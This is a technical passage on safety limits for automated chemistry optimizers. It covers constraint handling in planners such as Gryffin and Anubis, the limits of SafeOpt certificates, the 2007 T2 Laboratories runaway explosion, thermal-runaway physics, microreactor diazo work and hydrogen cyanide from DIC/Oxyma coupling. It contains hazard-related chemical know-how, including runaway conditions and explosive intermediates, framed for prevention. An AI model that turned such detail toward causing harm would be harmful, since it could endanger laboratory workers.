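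If the cut-out has its own thermometer and fails once in 1,000 times, the operator's risk falls to about 3 in 10,000 per year. This is within the limit for workers but 300 times the broadly acceptable level, so under HSE's scheme the laboratory would have to consider further measures. A chemist could, for example, check B, the kernel and the seed before each campaign. With 20 campaigns of 50 experiments a year, this would take 20 reviews, compared with 1,000 if the chemist had to approve every experiment, and that effort would hardly be grossly disproportionate to protecting a life.

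## Self-driving laboratory software that learns constraints from failed experiments

SAFE-BOCP at least limits how many experiments may fail. Chemistry laboratory planners, the programs that choose the next experiment, usually set no such limit. They avoid combinations that chemists have already ruled out and learn any other constraints from failed experiments.

### Constraints that chemists know in advance

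Most planners assume that any value of one variable can go with any value of another. If the temperature range is 10 to 100 °C, which suits water, the planner may also propose 90 °C for tetrahydrofuran, a solvent that boils at 66 °C. In *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) extended a planner called Gryffin so that chemists can exclude such combinations.

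The chemist writes a short Python function that takes a proposed experiment and reports whether it is allowed. The function can cover a container's volume, a solvent's boiling point or reagents that are dangerous together. Gryffin then chooses each experiment as follows:

1. It draws random settings from the whole range and discards the forbidden ones.
2. It adjusts the remaining settings in small steps to improve their acquisition scores, and stops adjusting a setting when the next step would be forbidden.
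3. It proposes the setting with the best score.

One test used a reaction that attaches organic groups to buckminsterfullerene. The planner first had to find conditions under which at least 90% of the molecules carried one or two groups, because a third group makes the material worse for solar cells. It then had to minimize the cost of the reagents. It could set the temperature between 100 and 150 °C and the flow of each of two reagents up to 200 microlitres per minute. The total flow had to stay between 10 and 310 microlitres per minute, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. These rules allow about 40% of the possible flow combinations.

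The team replaced the reactor with a neural network trained on data from earlier real runs, and gave each method 100 simulated experiments. Gryffin's experiments all met the flow rules. All the methods soon reached the target yield, but Gryffin found cheaper recipes sooner than random search, a genetic algorithm and another Bayesian optimization program.

For hazards that chemists already understand, a written constraint function gives stronger protection than a SafeOpt certificate. The check involves no statistics, so it has no failure probability, and the planner cannot propose a forbidden setting if the function is correct. But the function covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include.

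A rule can also look more certain than it is. In another test, Hickman and colleagues allowed only the 959 of 1,408 candidate molecules for which a scoring model predicted a better than 90% chance that route-planning software could find a way to make them. The planner enforced this rule perfectly, but the rule was based on predictions. If a laboratory based a hazard rule on a similar model, its safety limits would include the model's mistakes.

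### Estimating the chance that an experiment will work

Chemists often discover a constraint only when an experiment fails, for example because the intended product does not form or decomposes before anyone can measure it. The result then shows only whether the experiment met the constraint, not how close it came to the boundary.

In *Optimization Under Unknown Constraints*, Gramacy and Lee (2010) combined a regression model that predicts the quantity of interest with a classifier that estimates the chance that a setting satisfies the constraint. Their work concerned computer simulations and health policy, where an experiment that breaks the constraint can still return a useful number. They argued that a forbidden setting is sometimes worth testing on purpose, because the result may help locate the best allowed one.

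Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, used a simpler score, which multiplies the expected improvement by the chance of satisfying each of K constraints:

a(x) = EI(x) · P(C₁ holds at x) · … · P(C_K holds at x)

This rule favoured the 85 °C setting in the earlier peak-temperature example. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) reports that the rule did better than Gramacy and Lee's criterion when Gelbart and colleagues compared the two on a program that sorts documents by topic.

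Gelbart and colleagues' method also has a δ, but it covers only the final recommended setting, not every experiment in the campaign as SafeOpt's δ does. The shared symbol could mislead someone reviewing a laboratory's safety settings.

They wrote that if certain reagents explode together, the chemist should code that constraint in advance, because nobody wants to find the boundary "by trial and error explosions of our laboratory".

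### The strategies compared in Anubis

*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on chemistry problems and provides the software in Atlas, an open-source planning library. It assumes that a failed experiment shows only that it failed and gives no measurement of the objective. The paper does not cover safe optimization, and it assumes that constraint violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic".

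Their classifier is a Gaussian process with an extra step. It gives each setting a hidden score, which successes nearby push up and failures push down, and an S-shaped curve converts the score into a probability P between 0 and 1. The team compared 11 strategies, including random choice:

- **Simple strategies** do without the classifier's advice. One gives a failed experiment the worst result seen so far, another ignores the failure, and a third fills in the result that the regression model had predicted.
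- **Weighting** multiplies the acquisition score by P.
- **Thresholds** exclude every setting where P is not above a chosen value t.
- **Blending** adds the acquisition score α and P in proportions that depend on the share c of experiments that have failed so far: (1 − cᵗ) · α + cᵗ · P.

The paper reverses the effect of the blending setting t. It associates a larger t with less risk, but because c is below 1, a larger t makes cᵗ smaller and gives the classifier less influence. The team's version of "ignore the failure" is this formula with t set to 1,000. A chemist who followed the paper's explanation could make a search riskier while trying to make it more cautious.

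In the first tests, the team ran 100 experiments with each strategy on artificial functions and repeated this 100 times. On the four functions with continuous variables, between 63% and 94% of experiments failed when the software ignored failures, because a failure left the model unchanged and the software kept proposing the same bad setting. Discarding runs that an interlock had stopped was a concern in the accelerator tests for the same reason. Giving failures the worst value seen so far cut the failure rate to between 3% and 9%, but the penalty spread to good settings near the boundary and made the optimum harder to find.

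One of these functions is an especially clear example of how an optimizer uses the risk it is allowed. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, experiments failed 83.6%, 49.6% and 16.0% of the time, close to the 80%, 50% and 20% that the thresholds permit. The best allowed settings probably lie along the boundary, as they did in the 2022 study's version of the function, so the search stayed where the predicted chance of success barely met the threshold.

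The other two tests used chemical data. In one, the software searched 1,276 possible perovskites, crystalline materials for solar cells, until it found one with suitable electronic properties. Earlier calculations had classed only 111 of them as stable, and an unstable one counted as a failure. In the other, the software looked for the most potent of 270 molecules that might block an enzyme involved in a form of leukaemia, and a failure meant that the synthesis did not work. Chemists had tried to make 96 of these molecules and succeeded with 71, and models supplied the rest of the data.

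| Strategy | Perovskites tested | Of which failed | Drug molecules tested | Of which failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.6% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Worst value so far | 4.2% | 80.4% | 11.9% | 25.4% |
| Ignore the failure | 8.9% | 86.9% | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Fill in the prediction | 5.8% | 83.7% | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Weighting | 5.0% | 85.4% | 8.0% | 27.6% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 5.7% | 83.9% | 8.3% | 28.7% |
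| Threshold 0.5 | 4.1% | 74.8% | 10.9% | 27.8% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 5.8% | 78.5% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Blending, t = 0.5 | 4.7% | 77.3% | 11.2% | 28.5% |
| Blending, t = 1 | 4.9% | 76.1% | 10.6% | 32.5% |
| Blending, t = 2 | 3.9% | 78.3% | 10.3% | 27.7% |

Hickman and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.5 or blending with t = 1 for general use. The classifier clearly helped in the perovskite search, where most materials were unstable. With a threshold of 0.5, the search tested about 52 materials, of which 39 failed. When it ignored failures, it tested about 114, of which 99 failed. The classifier therefore avoided about 60 failed experiments. Hickman and colleagues claim it avoided about 180, which is 14% of all 1,276 materials, but no strategy tested anywhere near 180 materials.

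Only about a fifth of the drug molecules were impossible to make, and ignoring failures was the quickest strategy. It finished in about 21 experiments, with 7 failures, a rate of 32.8%. The strategy with a threshold of 0.8 had the lowest failure rate, 19.9%, but needed about 44 experiments and so had about 9 failures. If each failure could injure someone, the strategy with the lower rate would have been more dangerous. This reversal did not occur when the team repeated the search with three target enzymes.

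### Why the classifier cannot keep the first failures from happening

A classifier uses examples of failure to learn where experiments fail. The reaction in the earlier thermal example exceeds its temperature limit when the bath is above 65 °C. Suppose the software records only whether each run stayed within that limit, and runs at 40, 45, 50 and 55 °C have all succeeded. The classifier predicts a high chance of success near those temperatures, falling to 50% far from them, where it has no data. With the weighting rule, the search might then go as follows.

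| Bath temperature | Expected improvement in yield | Score at the start | Score after 80 °C fails | Score after 70 °C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 1 | 90% × 1 = 0.9 | 90% × 1 = 0.9 | 80% × 1 = 0.8 |
| 70 °C | 4 | 65% × 4 = 2.6 | 40% × 4 = 1.6 | 10% × 4 = 0.4 |
| 80 °C | 6 | 50% × 6 = 3.0 | 10% × 6 = 0.6 | 5% × 6 = 0.3 |

The software runs experiments at 80 °C and then 70 °C, and tries the safe setting only after both have broken the limit. SafeOpt could not have run either, because its safe set ended at 61 °C after the run at 55 °C. The weighting rule allows any setting whose expected improvement is large enough to make up for the risk, so it does not bound the number or size of violations.

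The weighting in *Anubis* would have given the classifier even less influence. Hickman and colleagues counted every probability of success above 50% as 50%, to stop the search from getting stuck in regions where success was almost certain. A setting with a 49% chance of failure therefore gets the same weight as one with a 1% chance. This is sensible if the goal is to find good materials quickly, but it removes the distinction that matters most for safety.

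A threshold looks closer to a safety rule. At 0.8, only the 60 °C setting would pass at the start of the example. This assumes the classifier returns to 50% where it has no data. Some software instead estimates that default from the results, and four successes with no failures would raise it, perhaps enough for 80 °C to pass too.

Even with an accurate classifier, a threshold of 0.8 leaves a lot of risk. In a campaign of 40 experiments that each have an 80% chance of success, about 8 would fail. Yet *Anubis* recommends a value near 0.8 for the most inconvenient failures, and its examples include "the preparation of dangerous substances". It is unclear whether this phrase means that the failed experiment makes something dangerous or that someone has to prepare hazardous materials again. In the first case, 0.8 would be far too low.

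Raising the threshold to 0.999 would limit failures to one in 1,000 experiments, but only if the classifier's probabilities were accurate at that level. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need to run about 3,000 experiments at such settings without a failure, far more than a campaign of 40 or 100 experiments provides.

### When failures are an acceptable price

For the perovskites, a rule against failures would have made the search pointless. More than 90% of the candidates were unstable, and the search had to identify them by testing. SafeOpt would also have needed a meaningful measure of distance between metal or organic ions to certify a new material from its neighbours. Testing an unstable candidate takes time but does no damage, and the result helps the classifier avoid similar candidates.

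Recording failures has also helped real laboratories. Wakabayashi and Otsuka searched for conditions to grow thin films of strontium ruthenate, a conducting oxide, but the intended crystal sometimes failed to form. The software gave each failed run the worst value seen so far. After only 35 growth runs, the team had produced strained films with the best electrical quality reported for that type. In simulations, adding a classifier made the search more cautious, which could slow it when the best conditions were close to those that failed.

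If failures have such minor consequences, a chemist has little reason to approve each experiment. The laboratory also does not need a target rate like SAFE-BOCP's, because it can stop when it runs out of time or material.

### One label for harmless and dangerous failures

The software can safely treat failures as harmless only if all of them are. Suppose two settings each have a 70% chance of success and the same expected improvement. At the first, every failed run simply forms no product. At the second, one run in 100 overheats and bursts the tube, and the other failures form no product. If the laboratory records every bad outcome as "failed", the planner gives both settings the same score.

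A stricter threshold is a poor remedy because it applies to all failures combined. To keep burst tubes below one in 1,000 this way, the laboratory would have to keep all failures below one in 1,000, which would rule out most of the search space just to exclude a few dangerous settings. A separate classifier for burst tubes would avoid that, but it would have nothing to learn from until tubes had burst.

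A run whose peak temperature comes within 1 K of the limit also counts as a success, so it raises the classifier's estimate of the probability that hotter settings nearby are safe. Modelling the temperature itself would avoid this.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend sorting bad outcomes by cause:

- A failed synthesis says something about the settings and belongs in the model.
- A measurement or communication error may only mean that someone should measure again.
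- A run stopped by a hardware interlock or by an operator needs its own record.

The last distinction matters most for safety. If the software records an interlock stop as a measurement error, the natural response is to repeat the experiment, which runs the dangerous setting again. Yet a table in the same review lists "unsafe operation" alongside peeling films, short-circuited devices and missing data, and suggests failure-aware or constrained optimization for all of them. The review's text is more careful and treats known safety limits separately.

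### Whether current planners have a safe mode

The August 2026 review covers a wide range of materials and chemistry laboratories, so it is a good place to look for a planner with a safe optimization mode. It describes safe Bayesian optimization in general terms, as a more conservative method related to feasibility thresholds. Its examples of constrained searches include alloys, electrosprayed polymer particles, and silicon films held to five quality limits. The software in these examples uses known limits or estimates of feasibility, and the review does not present any of them as safe optimization. It names BoTorch, COMBO and scikit-learn as software that laboratories can build on, but does not mention a safe mode in any of them.

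The review cannot cover every program, so some planner may well have a safe mode, but one in common use would probably have appeared there. A laboratory that calls its software "constraint-aware" therefore most likely means that it uses known limits and feasibility estimates, neither of which guarantees that an unfamiliar setting is safe.

A programmer could add a safe mode through the function that Gryffin already accepts. The function would replace fixed rules with a Gaussian process model of peak temperature, updated after every run, and would allow a setting only if the model's upper estimate was below the limit. This mode would have the same requirements as SafeOpt, including a safe seed and a valid confidence multiplier. Gryffin also finds allowed settings by drawing random ones, and Hickman and colleagues warn that this becomes inefficient when less than about 1% of the range is allowed.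 With six variables, as in the Suzuki coupling, a safe set that covered 40% of each variable's range would be only 0.4% of the whole. The programmer would have to start with a much smaller search range and widen it as the safe set grew.

Without such an addition, the planner relies on the list of forbidden combinations to avoid hazards. A chemist can approve that list once per campaign but must also approve the failure labels, because someone has to decide which outcomes the software may repeat to learn from and which should stop the campaign the first time they occur.

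## The T2 Laboratories explosion and reactions that change abruptly with temperature

A chemist can forbid a dangerous combination of settings only if somebody knows it is dangerous. T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, apparently did not know that its main process could set off a second, far more violent reaction about 20 °C above the normal operating temperature. Its reactor exploded on 19 December 2007, killing four employees and injuring 32 people.

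People ran the whole process at T2, without an optimizer. The accident is relevant because it tests the smoothness assumption, which lets SafeOpt treat a safe result at one setting as evidence about nearby settings.

### Batch 175

T2 made a petrol additive in batches in a 9,300-litre vessel. In the first of three steps, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in the solvent diglyme, giving off hydrogen and heat. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the procedure was to heat the mixture until the reaction started, turn off the heating at about 149 °C and let the heat of the reaction raise the temperature further. At about 182 °C, the operator started the cooling system, which fed water into a jacket around the vessel, where it boiled away.

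During Batch 175, the temperature kept rising after that point. At 1:23 pm, the operator had a colleague phone the company's two owners about a cooling problem. One of them, a chemical engineer, came to the control room and then went out to the reactor. He told an employee that he expected a fire and motioned people to get away. At 1:33 pm, the vessel burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 640 kg of TNT. Of the 32 injured, 28 worked at neighbouring businesses.

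The investigators considered contamination, wrong quantities and excessive heating, and concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. They could not tell which part had failed. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe or a faulty temperature reading could each have disabled the cooling, because the system had no backup. T2 did no preventive maintenance on the cooling system and ran its parts until they broke.

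The loss of cooling explains why the first reaction overheated, but most of the explosion's violence came from a second reaction. Above about 199 °C, sodium reacts with the diglyme. In sealed laboratory tests of T2's recipe, this reaction heated the mixture at up to 1,300 °C per minute, or about 22 °C per second. The owners were probably unaware of it, although a 1960 patent that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists as related to the process suggests that such a reaction occurs slightly above T2's normal operating temperature.

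T2 had several of the human checkpoints that a self-driving laboratory might drop. Its owners had approved the recipe, and an operator watching the batch noticed the problem ten minutes before the explosion. Neither prevented the accident, because an expert's approval gives no protection against a reaction the expert has never heard of. Supervision also put the operator and the engineer close to the vessel, and both died in the control room 15 metres away.

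### Heat production against heat removal

Most reactions speed up as they get hotter. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate constant k, which sets how fast a reaction runs at a given concentration:

k = A · exp(−E / (R · T))

T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant and A is a constant for the reaction. E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that molecules must overcome to react.

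Suppose E is 100 kJ/mol. Between 50 and 100 °C, the rate rises by a factor of

exp[(100,000 / 8.314) · (1/323.15 − 1/373.15)] ≈ 147

The slope of the rate, k · E / (R · T²), rises by a factor of about 110 over the same range. A chemist who measured the slope at 50 °C and used it as a Lipschitz constant would therefore greatly underestimate the rate at 100 °C. If the rate at 50 °C is 1 unit, the slope there is 0.115 units per degree, and the Lipschitz bound allows a rate of at most 6.8 units at 100 °C, where the true rate is 147 units.

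For a single reaction, a simple remedy is to use the logarithm of the rate. Its slope is 0.115 per degree at 50 °C and 0.086 at 100 °C, so a Lipschitz constant measured at the cooler end would remain valid at the hotter one. This does not work for peak temperature, the quantity a laboratory usually has to limit, because peak temperature depends on both how fast the reaction produces heat and how fast the vessel loses it.

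For a vessel in a bath at temperature T_c, the rate of heat removal is

Q = U · S · (T − T_c)

where S is the area of the wall and U is the heat that passes through each square metre per second for each degree of difference. Removal therefore grows in a straight line with the temperature of the contents, whereas production grows roughly exponentially.

The contents settle at a temperature where the two rates are equal. If they get slightly warmer than that, removal increases more than production and they cool down again. A warmer bath raises this balance point, until eventually the production curve only just touches the removal line. At that critical point the two rates are equal and so are their slopes, which gives

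T − T_c = R · T² / E

With an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol and contents at 91 °C, the difference is 11 K. If the bath is any hotter, heat production exceeds heat removal at every temperature the contents could realistically reach. The mixture then has no steady state and keeps heating until the reagent runs out or the vessel fails, which is called a thermal runaway. *Safety assessment in development and operation of modular continuous-flow processes* (Kockmann, Thenée and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "parametric sensitivity" for the way a small deviation in one quantity can start a runaway.

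The table applies this model to a vessel whose critical point is at a bath temperature of 80 °C. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the reagent's concentration stays constant before a runaway.

| Bath temperature | Temperature of the contents | Rise for each further degree in the bath |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 60.5 °C | 1.1 K |
| 70 °C | 71.7 °C | 1.2 K |
| 75 °C | 78.4 °C | 1.5 K |
| 78 °C | 83.5 °C | 2.1 K |
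| 79.5 °C | 87.4 °C | 3.8 K |
| 80.5 °C | No steady state | Runaway |

The runaway's peak temperature depends on the adiabatic temperature rise, the amount by which the full reaction would heat the mixture without any cooling. If this is 150 K, the peak with the bath at 80.5 °C could approach 230 °C. One extra degree in the bath would then raise the peak by more than 100 K.

In a real batch, the reagent is used up as it reacts, so the jump becomes a steep but continuous rise. A Lipschitz constant then exists, but it can be many times larger than anything a chemist would measure in a cooler bath.

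### Certificates that reach past the critical point

Suppose the contents must stay below 110 °C, the candidate settings are half a degree apart, and the software uses a Lipschitz constant of 2 K per degree, which seems cautious because the true slope between 60 and 70 °C never exceeds 1.3. An uneventful run at 60 °C has a thermal margin of 49.5 K. From that single experiment, SafeOpt certifies every setting within 24.7 degrees of 60 °C, up to 84.5 °C, including nine settings beyond the critical point.

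Doubling the constant to 4 only delays the mistake. The first step then ends at 72 °C, and after a run there the software certifies 80.5 °C as safe. The constant would have to be at least about 38 to keep 80.5 °C out of the safe set however the search proceeds. At 40, the software would need about 30 experiments to get from 60 to 79.5 °C, and no result from the cooler half of that range would suggest that the constant needed to be so high.

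LoSBO has the same problem, because its guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant. The variant of SafeOpt that relies only on the model's intervals has it too, because a length scale fitted to the gentle part of the curve makes those intervals too narrow a few degrees further on, where the true function jumps.

With small enough steps, a search would get some warning from the slope, which more than triples between 60 and 79.5 °C. A programmer could set the equipment to stop when the slope starts to climb. But a second reaction, like the one at 62 °C in the earlier example, may give no such warning. T2's process could fail in both ways. While the cooling worked, the mixture stayed close to 180 °C. With too little cooling, it passed 199 °C, and in the sealed tests it then peaked at 475 °C in one run and 661 °C in another.

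The critical bath temperature also changes when the equipment changes. If mineral scale in the jacket halved the heat removal in the example, the critical bath temperature would fall from 80 to about 72.5 °C. The bath setting of 75 °C, which used to hold the contents at 78 °C, would cause a runaway. As with a new lot of reagent, SafeOpt would still list that setting as safe.

### What a long safe record proves

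T2 had completed 174 batches before the one that exploded. If an outcome has not happened in 174 independent trials under unchanged conditions, the 95% upper bound on its probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/174) ≈ 1.7% per batch

This is much less reassuring than the number of batches suggests. By December 2007, T2 was making three batches a week. If each batch had a 1.7% risk of explosion, a plant running 150 batches a year would have about a 92% chance of at least one explosion in that year.

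The real record was also weaker than 174 uneventful batches. None ended in an explosion, but Batches 1, 5 and 10 overheated unexpectedly in the same step that later failed, and Batch 5 was an outright runaway. T2 responded by adjusting the recipe and adding cooling. Because it changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, it never isolated the cause. After Batch 11, the owner who was a chemical engineer told investors that the start-up had succeeded. The fire destroyed the records of later batches, so nobody can check how close any of them came to another runaway.

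From Batch 42 onwards, T2 made each batch a third larger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of a new chemical analysis for this change, although the larger batches could release more energy and probably needed more cooling. Only 133 of the batches before the explosion were this large, which raises the upper bound to 2.2%.

Even a perfect record would mainly have been a test of the cooling system. If the cooling failed badly in one of every 200 batches on average, a plant would still have a 42% chance of completing 174 batches without a failure. A batch whose cooling works stays below 199 °C and gives no information about what happens above that temperature.

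The laboratory work had the same gap. One of the owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor and reported that they never exceeded 193 °C, about six degrees below the start of the second reaction. The batches needed occasional heating and no cooling, because a small vessel loses heat easily. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume has one twenty-first as much wall area per litre. In the earlier example, that change alone would lower the critical bath temperature from 80 °C to about 49 °C.

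This kind of statistic calls for even more caution in a self-driving laboratory. The bound of 1.7% applies to repeated runs under the same conditions, but an optimizer changes the conditions by design. After 174 safe experiments, the 175th may be the first at its setting, and optimizers tend to choose settings at the edge of the safe set.

### Finding the second reaction with a calorimeter

T2 could arguably have found the hazard in advance with a calorimeter, which measures the heat that a small sample gives off as it warms up. For safety tests, engineers use cells that lose very little heat, so that a few millilitres behave more like the contents of a large tank. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board ran 12 such tests after the accident and found the second reaction.

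The results depended heavily on how the tests were set up. The first six tests used a small cell open to a larger protective vessel. They showed two releases of heat, the second larger, but some of the reactant and solvent evaporated and carried heat away. The investigators then switched to a 116 mL cell with better stirring.

| Contents of the 116 mL cell | Cell | Peak temperature | Peak pressure |
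|---|---|---|---|
| T2's recipe | Open | 370 °C | 7 bar |
| T2's recipe | Open | 355 °C | 5 bar |
| T2's recipe | Sealed | 475 °C | 104 bar |
| T2's recipe | Sealed | 661 °C | 123 bar |
| Sodium and diglyme only | Sealed | 694 °C | 110 bar |

All three sealed cells in the table burst. A fourth sealed test, also of only sodium and diglyme, leaked and gave no result. A company that ran only the open tests would have discovered the second reaction but might have expected a pressure of about 7 bar. Pressures in the sealed tests exceeded 100 bar, and T2's reactor had a maximum working pressure of 41 bar.

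The results also showed that releasing pressure earlier would probably have prevented the explosion. T2's reactor had a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to release pressure, set to open at about 28 bar and apparently sized for the hydrogen produced in normal operation. The investigators calculated that a disk with that setting, however large, probably could not have saved the vessel once the second reaction had begun. A disk set to about 5 bar would probably have opened during the first reaction, letting the solvent and reactant boil off and remove heat before the mixture reached 199 °C.

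In a self-driving laboratory, calorimetry before a campaign can reveal an unknown hazard. If it shows the second reaction appearing at 199 °C, a chemist can set a temperature limit well below that and choose a Lipschitz constant that fits the measured heat. However, calorimetry leaves several gaps.

A calorimeter tests one mixture at a time. In the small-cell tests, the second release of heat was strongest with a lower concentration of the organic reactant and excess sodium, so a test of the standard recipe alone might have understated the hazard. An optimizer that can change the proportions will soon propose mixtures that nobody has tested. The Suzuki coupling had four variables that altered the mixture, and testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take 16 samples.

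The onset temperature of 199 °C is the point at which the instrument can detect the reaction's heat. By the Arrhenius equation, the reaction also runs at lower temperatures, but more slowly. A large vessel that keeps its heat for hours may therefore run away from a lower starting temperature than a test cell would suggest, so the limit needs a margin that accounts for the size of the vessel and the length of the run.

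Even if T2 had known about the second reaction, its cooling system would still have needed a backup. And a calorimeter measures only heat, so it can miss a reaction that releases a toxic by-product.

A laboratory could go further and measure heat during the campaign. Löbbecke, Antes and colleagues (2007) built a flow calorimeter around a microreactor, in which liquids react in very narrow channels. The calorimeter responds in about 2 seconds, 20 to 30 times faster than conventional reaction calorimeters. With it, the software could model heat production directly at each new setting, which would give earlier warning than peak temperature. But the calorimeter would respond too slowly for the software to stop a reaction like the one at T2, which at its worst could heat the mixture by more than 40 °C in 2 seconds.

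### Small flow reactors

Another reply is to accept that some runaways will happen and keep them too small to do much harm. Bošković, Loebbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Diazoacetonitrile*, worked with a compound so explosive that they warn against ever handling it as a pure liquid. They made it in solution in a glass microreactor that holds 1.4 mL.

T2's vessel was about 6.6 million times larger than the 1.4 mL microreactor. If 1.4 mL of liquid released as much energy per millilitre as T2's reactor did, the explosion would be equivalent to about a tenth of a gram of TNT. At T2, a blast pressure of 0.07 bar reached an estimated 156 metres. Blast distances scale with the cube root of the energy, so the same pressure would reach about 80 cm from the microreactor. The explosion could still shatter the glass and injure someone standing over it, but a shield would probably be enough protection.

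Narrow channels also make a runaway less likely. A channel half a millimetre wide has roughly 3,000 times as much wall area per litre as a tank of T2's size, so it loses heat much faster and its critical point is at a much higher temperature. Kockmann and colleagues note that hot spots can still form, often where the channel contains a solid catalyst.

Araya Vargas, Schwarzer and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous optimization of continuous-flow diazo intermediates synthesis*, combined this approach with Bayesian optimization. Diazo compounds are useful building blocks that tend to decompose and give off nitrogen. The platform made three of them, including diazoacetonitrile, in a microfluidic reactor. An infrared spectrometer monitored the reaction, and the software used the results to adjust temperature, pressure, acid concentration and residence time (how long the mixture spends in the reactor).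 The software found the best conditions for each compound within a few hours. For diazoacetonitrile, the best residence time fell from 62 to 21 seconds, and the score being optimized rose by 27.3%.

The platform monitors temperature and pressure in real time to keep the reaction within limits that people set in advance. This is much closer to an interlock than to a SafeOpt certificate. The study is good evidence that a laboratory can let software choose experiments in hazardous chemistry without a person approving each one, if the volume is small and people have set sensible limits. However, it covered only three compounds, with a few hours of operation each, which is too little to estimate a failure rate.

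It also found that only a narrow range of acid concentrations worked well for a second compound, trifluoromethyl diazomethane, because acid helps both to form the compound and to destroy it. A model with a long length scale, which assumes that results change smoothly, could easily miss such a narrow range. Here the mistake would mostly reduce the yield, but decomposition also releases gas, which can raise the pressure.

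The main weakness of the small-volume argument is that a flow reactor is connected to larger vessels. At a residence time of 21 seconds, a 1.4 mL reactor sends 4 mL of solution per minute to the collecting vessel. In three hours that adds up to 720 mL, more than 500 times the reactor's volume. If the solvent evaporated there during an unattended weekend, the solution would become more concentrated and more dangerous, and the reactor's sensors would not detect it.

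Kockmann and colleagues point out that if the residence time is too short, most of the reagents leave the reactor unreacted and may react later in the collecting vessel. Including throughput among an optimizer's goals favors short residence times. The optimizer could therefore shift the release of heat from a channel that cools well to a bottle that hardly cools at all, while the reactor's temperature stayed well within its limit.

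Explosions can also travel from a reactor into neighbouring vessels. Kockmann and colleagues recommend valves that stop liquid or gas from flowing backwards, along with a stream that dilutes or quenches the mixture. In an extreme case they cite, channels had to be narrower than 0.1 mm to stop an explosion from spreading through a mixture of ethene and oxygen. *Safe scale up with exothermic reactions*, a trade article in CPP, describes a commercial flow reactor with a purge system that immediately empties it into a quench tank if the temperature, pressure or flow passes its limit. GoSafeOpt would need this kind of backup action in chemistry, although the purge still depends on sensors detecting the problem and does nothing about material already in the collecting vessel.

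A person approving a campaign on such equipment should therefore limit the volume of the feed and collecting vessels as well as the temperature and pressure. The approval should also lapse if anyone moves the recipe to a larger reactor. The best temperature in a half-millimetre channel may be far beyond the critical point of a tank, and T2 shows that a long series of small, uneventful batches reveals little about a large one.

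## Hydrogen cyanide in peptide coupling, a hazard no sensor was watching for

The second reaction at T2 produced heat, which a thermometer can detect. Other hazards do not affect any of the readings a laboratory takes. In 2019, chemists reported one such hazard in a routine step of peptide synthesis, where two standard reagents react with each other at room temperature and release hydrogen cyanide, a highly toxic gas.

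A peptide is a short chain of amino acids, and many medicines are peptides. Chemists usually build it one amino acid at a time, using coupling reagents to activate each amino acid so that it bonds to the chain. The reagents here are diisopropylcarbodiimide (DIC), which activates the amino acid, and Oxyma, an additive that limits side reactions.

### What chemists found and what they recommended

McFarland, Buser and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of Hydrogen Cyanide from the Reaction of Oxyma*, detected hydrogen cyanide at 20 °C in dimethylformamide (DMF), a common solvent for peptide coupling. They tracked its concentration with NMR spectroscopy, which identifies molecules in a solution by their magnetic signals. The gas formed when they added DIC to the mixture, and it kept forming after activation had finished if there was more Oxyma and DIC than the amino acid needed.

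By then, Oxyma had been available for ten years. *Peptides as Therapeutic Agents* dates it to 2009, when a team led by the chemist Albericio proposed it. Safety was part of its appeal, because the older additive HOBt is explosive when dry. In March 2020, an article on a peptide manufacturer's website described DIC and Oxyma as the most widely used coupling reagents in the field (Erny, 2020). The article summarized *Minimizing HCN in DIC/Oxyma-Mediated Amide Bond-Forming Reactions*, which found that the pair always forms hydrogen cyanide when chemists use it in DMF to build a peptide on a solid support. This is a standard way to make peptides, so many laboratories had probably been producing some of the gas for years without knowing it.

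The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, a group of drug companies run by the American Chemical Society's green chemistry institute, now publishes a warning about hydrogen cyanide on its *Peptide Synthesis* page. According to the page, the amount of gas depends on the solvent and the proportions of the reagents. The page describes a solvent mixture that reduces the amount when used with equal quantities of amino acid, Oxyma and DIC. It also mentions scavengers, which are additives that capture the cyanide.

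Another option is to replace DIC with a bulkier relative, TBEC. The chemical supplier Sigma-Aldrich tells customers that this eliminates the side reaction, but *Elevating 1-tert-Butyl-3-ethylcarbodiimide (TBEC) as a Reagent for Sustainable Peptide Synthesis* (2023) describes it only as a way to minimize hydrogen cyanide, so a laboratory that switches to TBEC should still test for the gas.

### Why a lower failure probability would not have helped

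Suppose a self-driving laboratory had optimized this coupling for yield in 2018, with limits on temperature and pressure. SafeOpt's guarantee would have covered only those two limits. Hydrogen cyanide would have needed a third constraint function, for the margin between its concentration and a safe limit. Without one, the concentration could have exceeded the limit in every experiment, even if δ were zero. The coupling works at room temperature, and a slow release of gas hardly changes the pressure in a vented vessel, so both measured margins could have stayed large throughout the campaign.

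More data would only have made the estimates of those two margins more accurate. A wider confidence multiplier, a better estimate of the RKHS norm and a fixed margin in degrees have the same limitation, because they all concern functions already in the model.

The optimizer could have made the hazard worse. Chemists often use extra reagent to push a reaction to completion. If a large excess raised the yield from 96% to 98%, the software, unlike a random search, would shift toward it, and the unused reagents would keep releasing gas after the coupling had finished.

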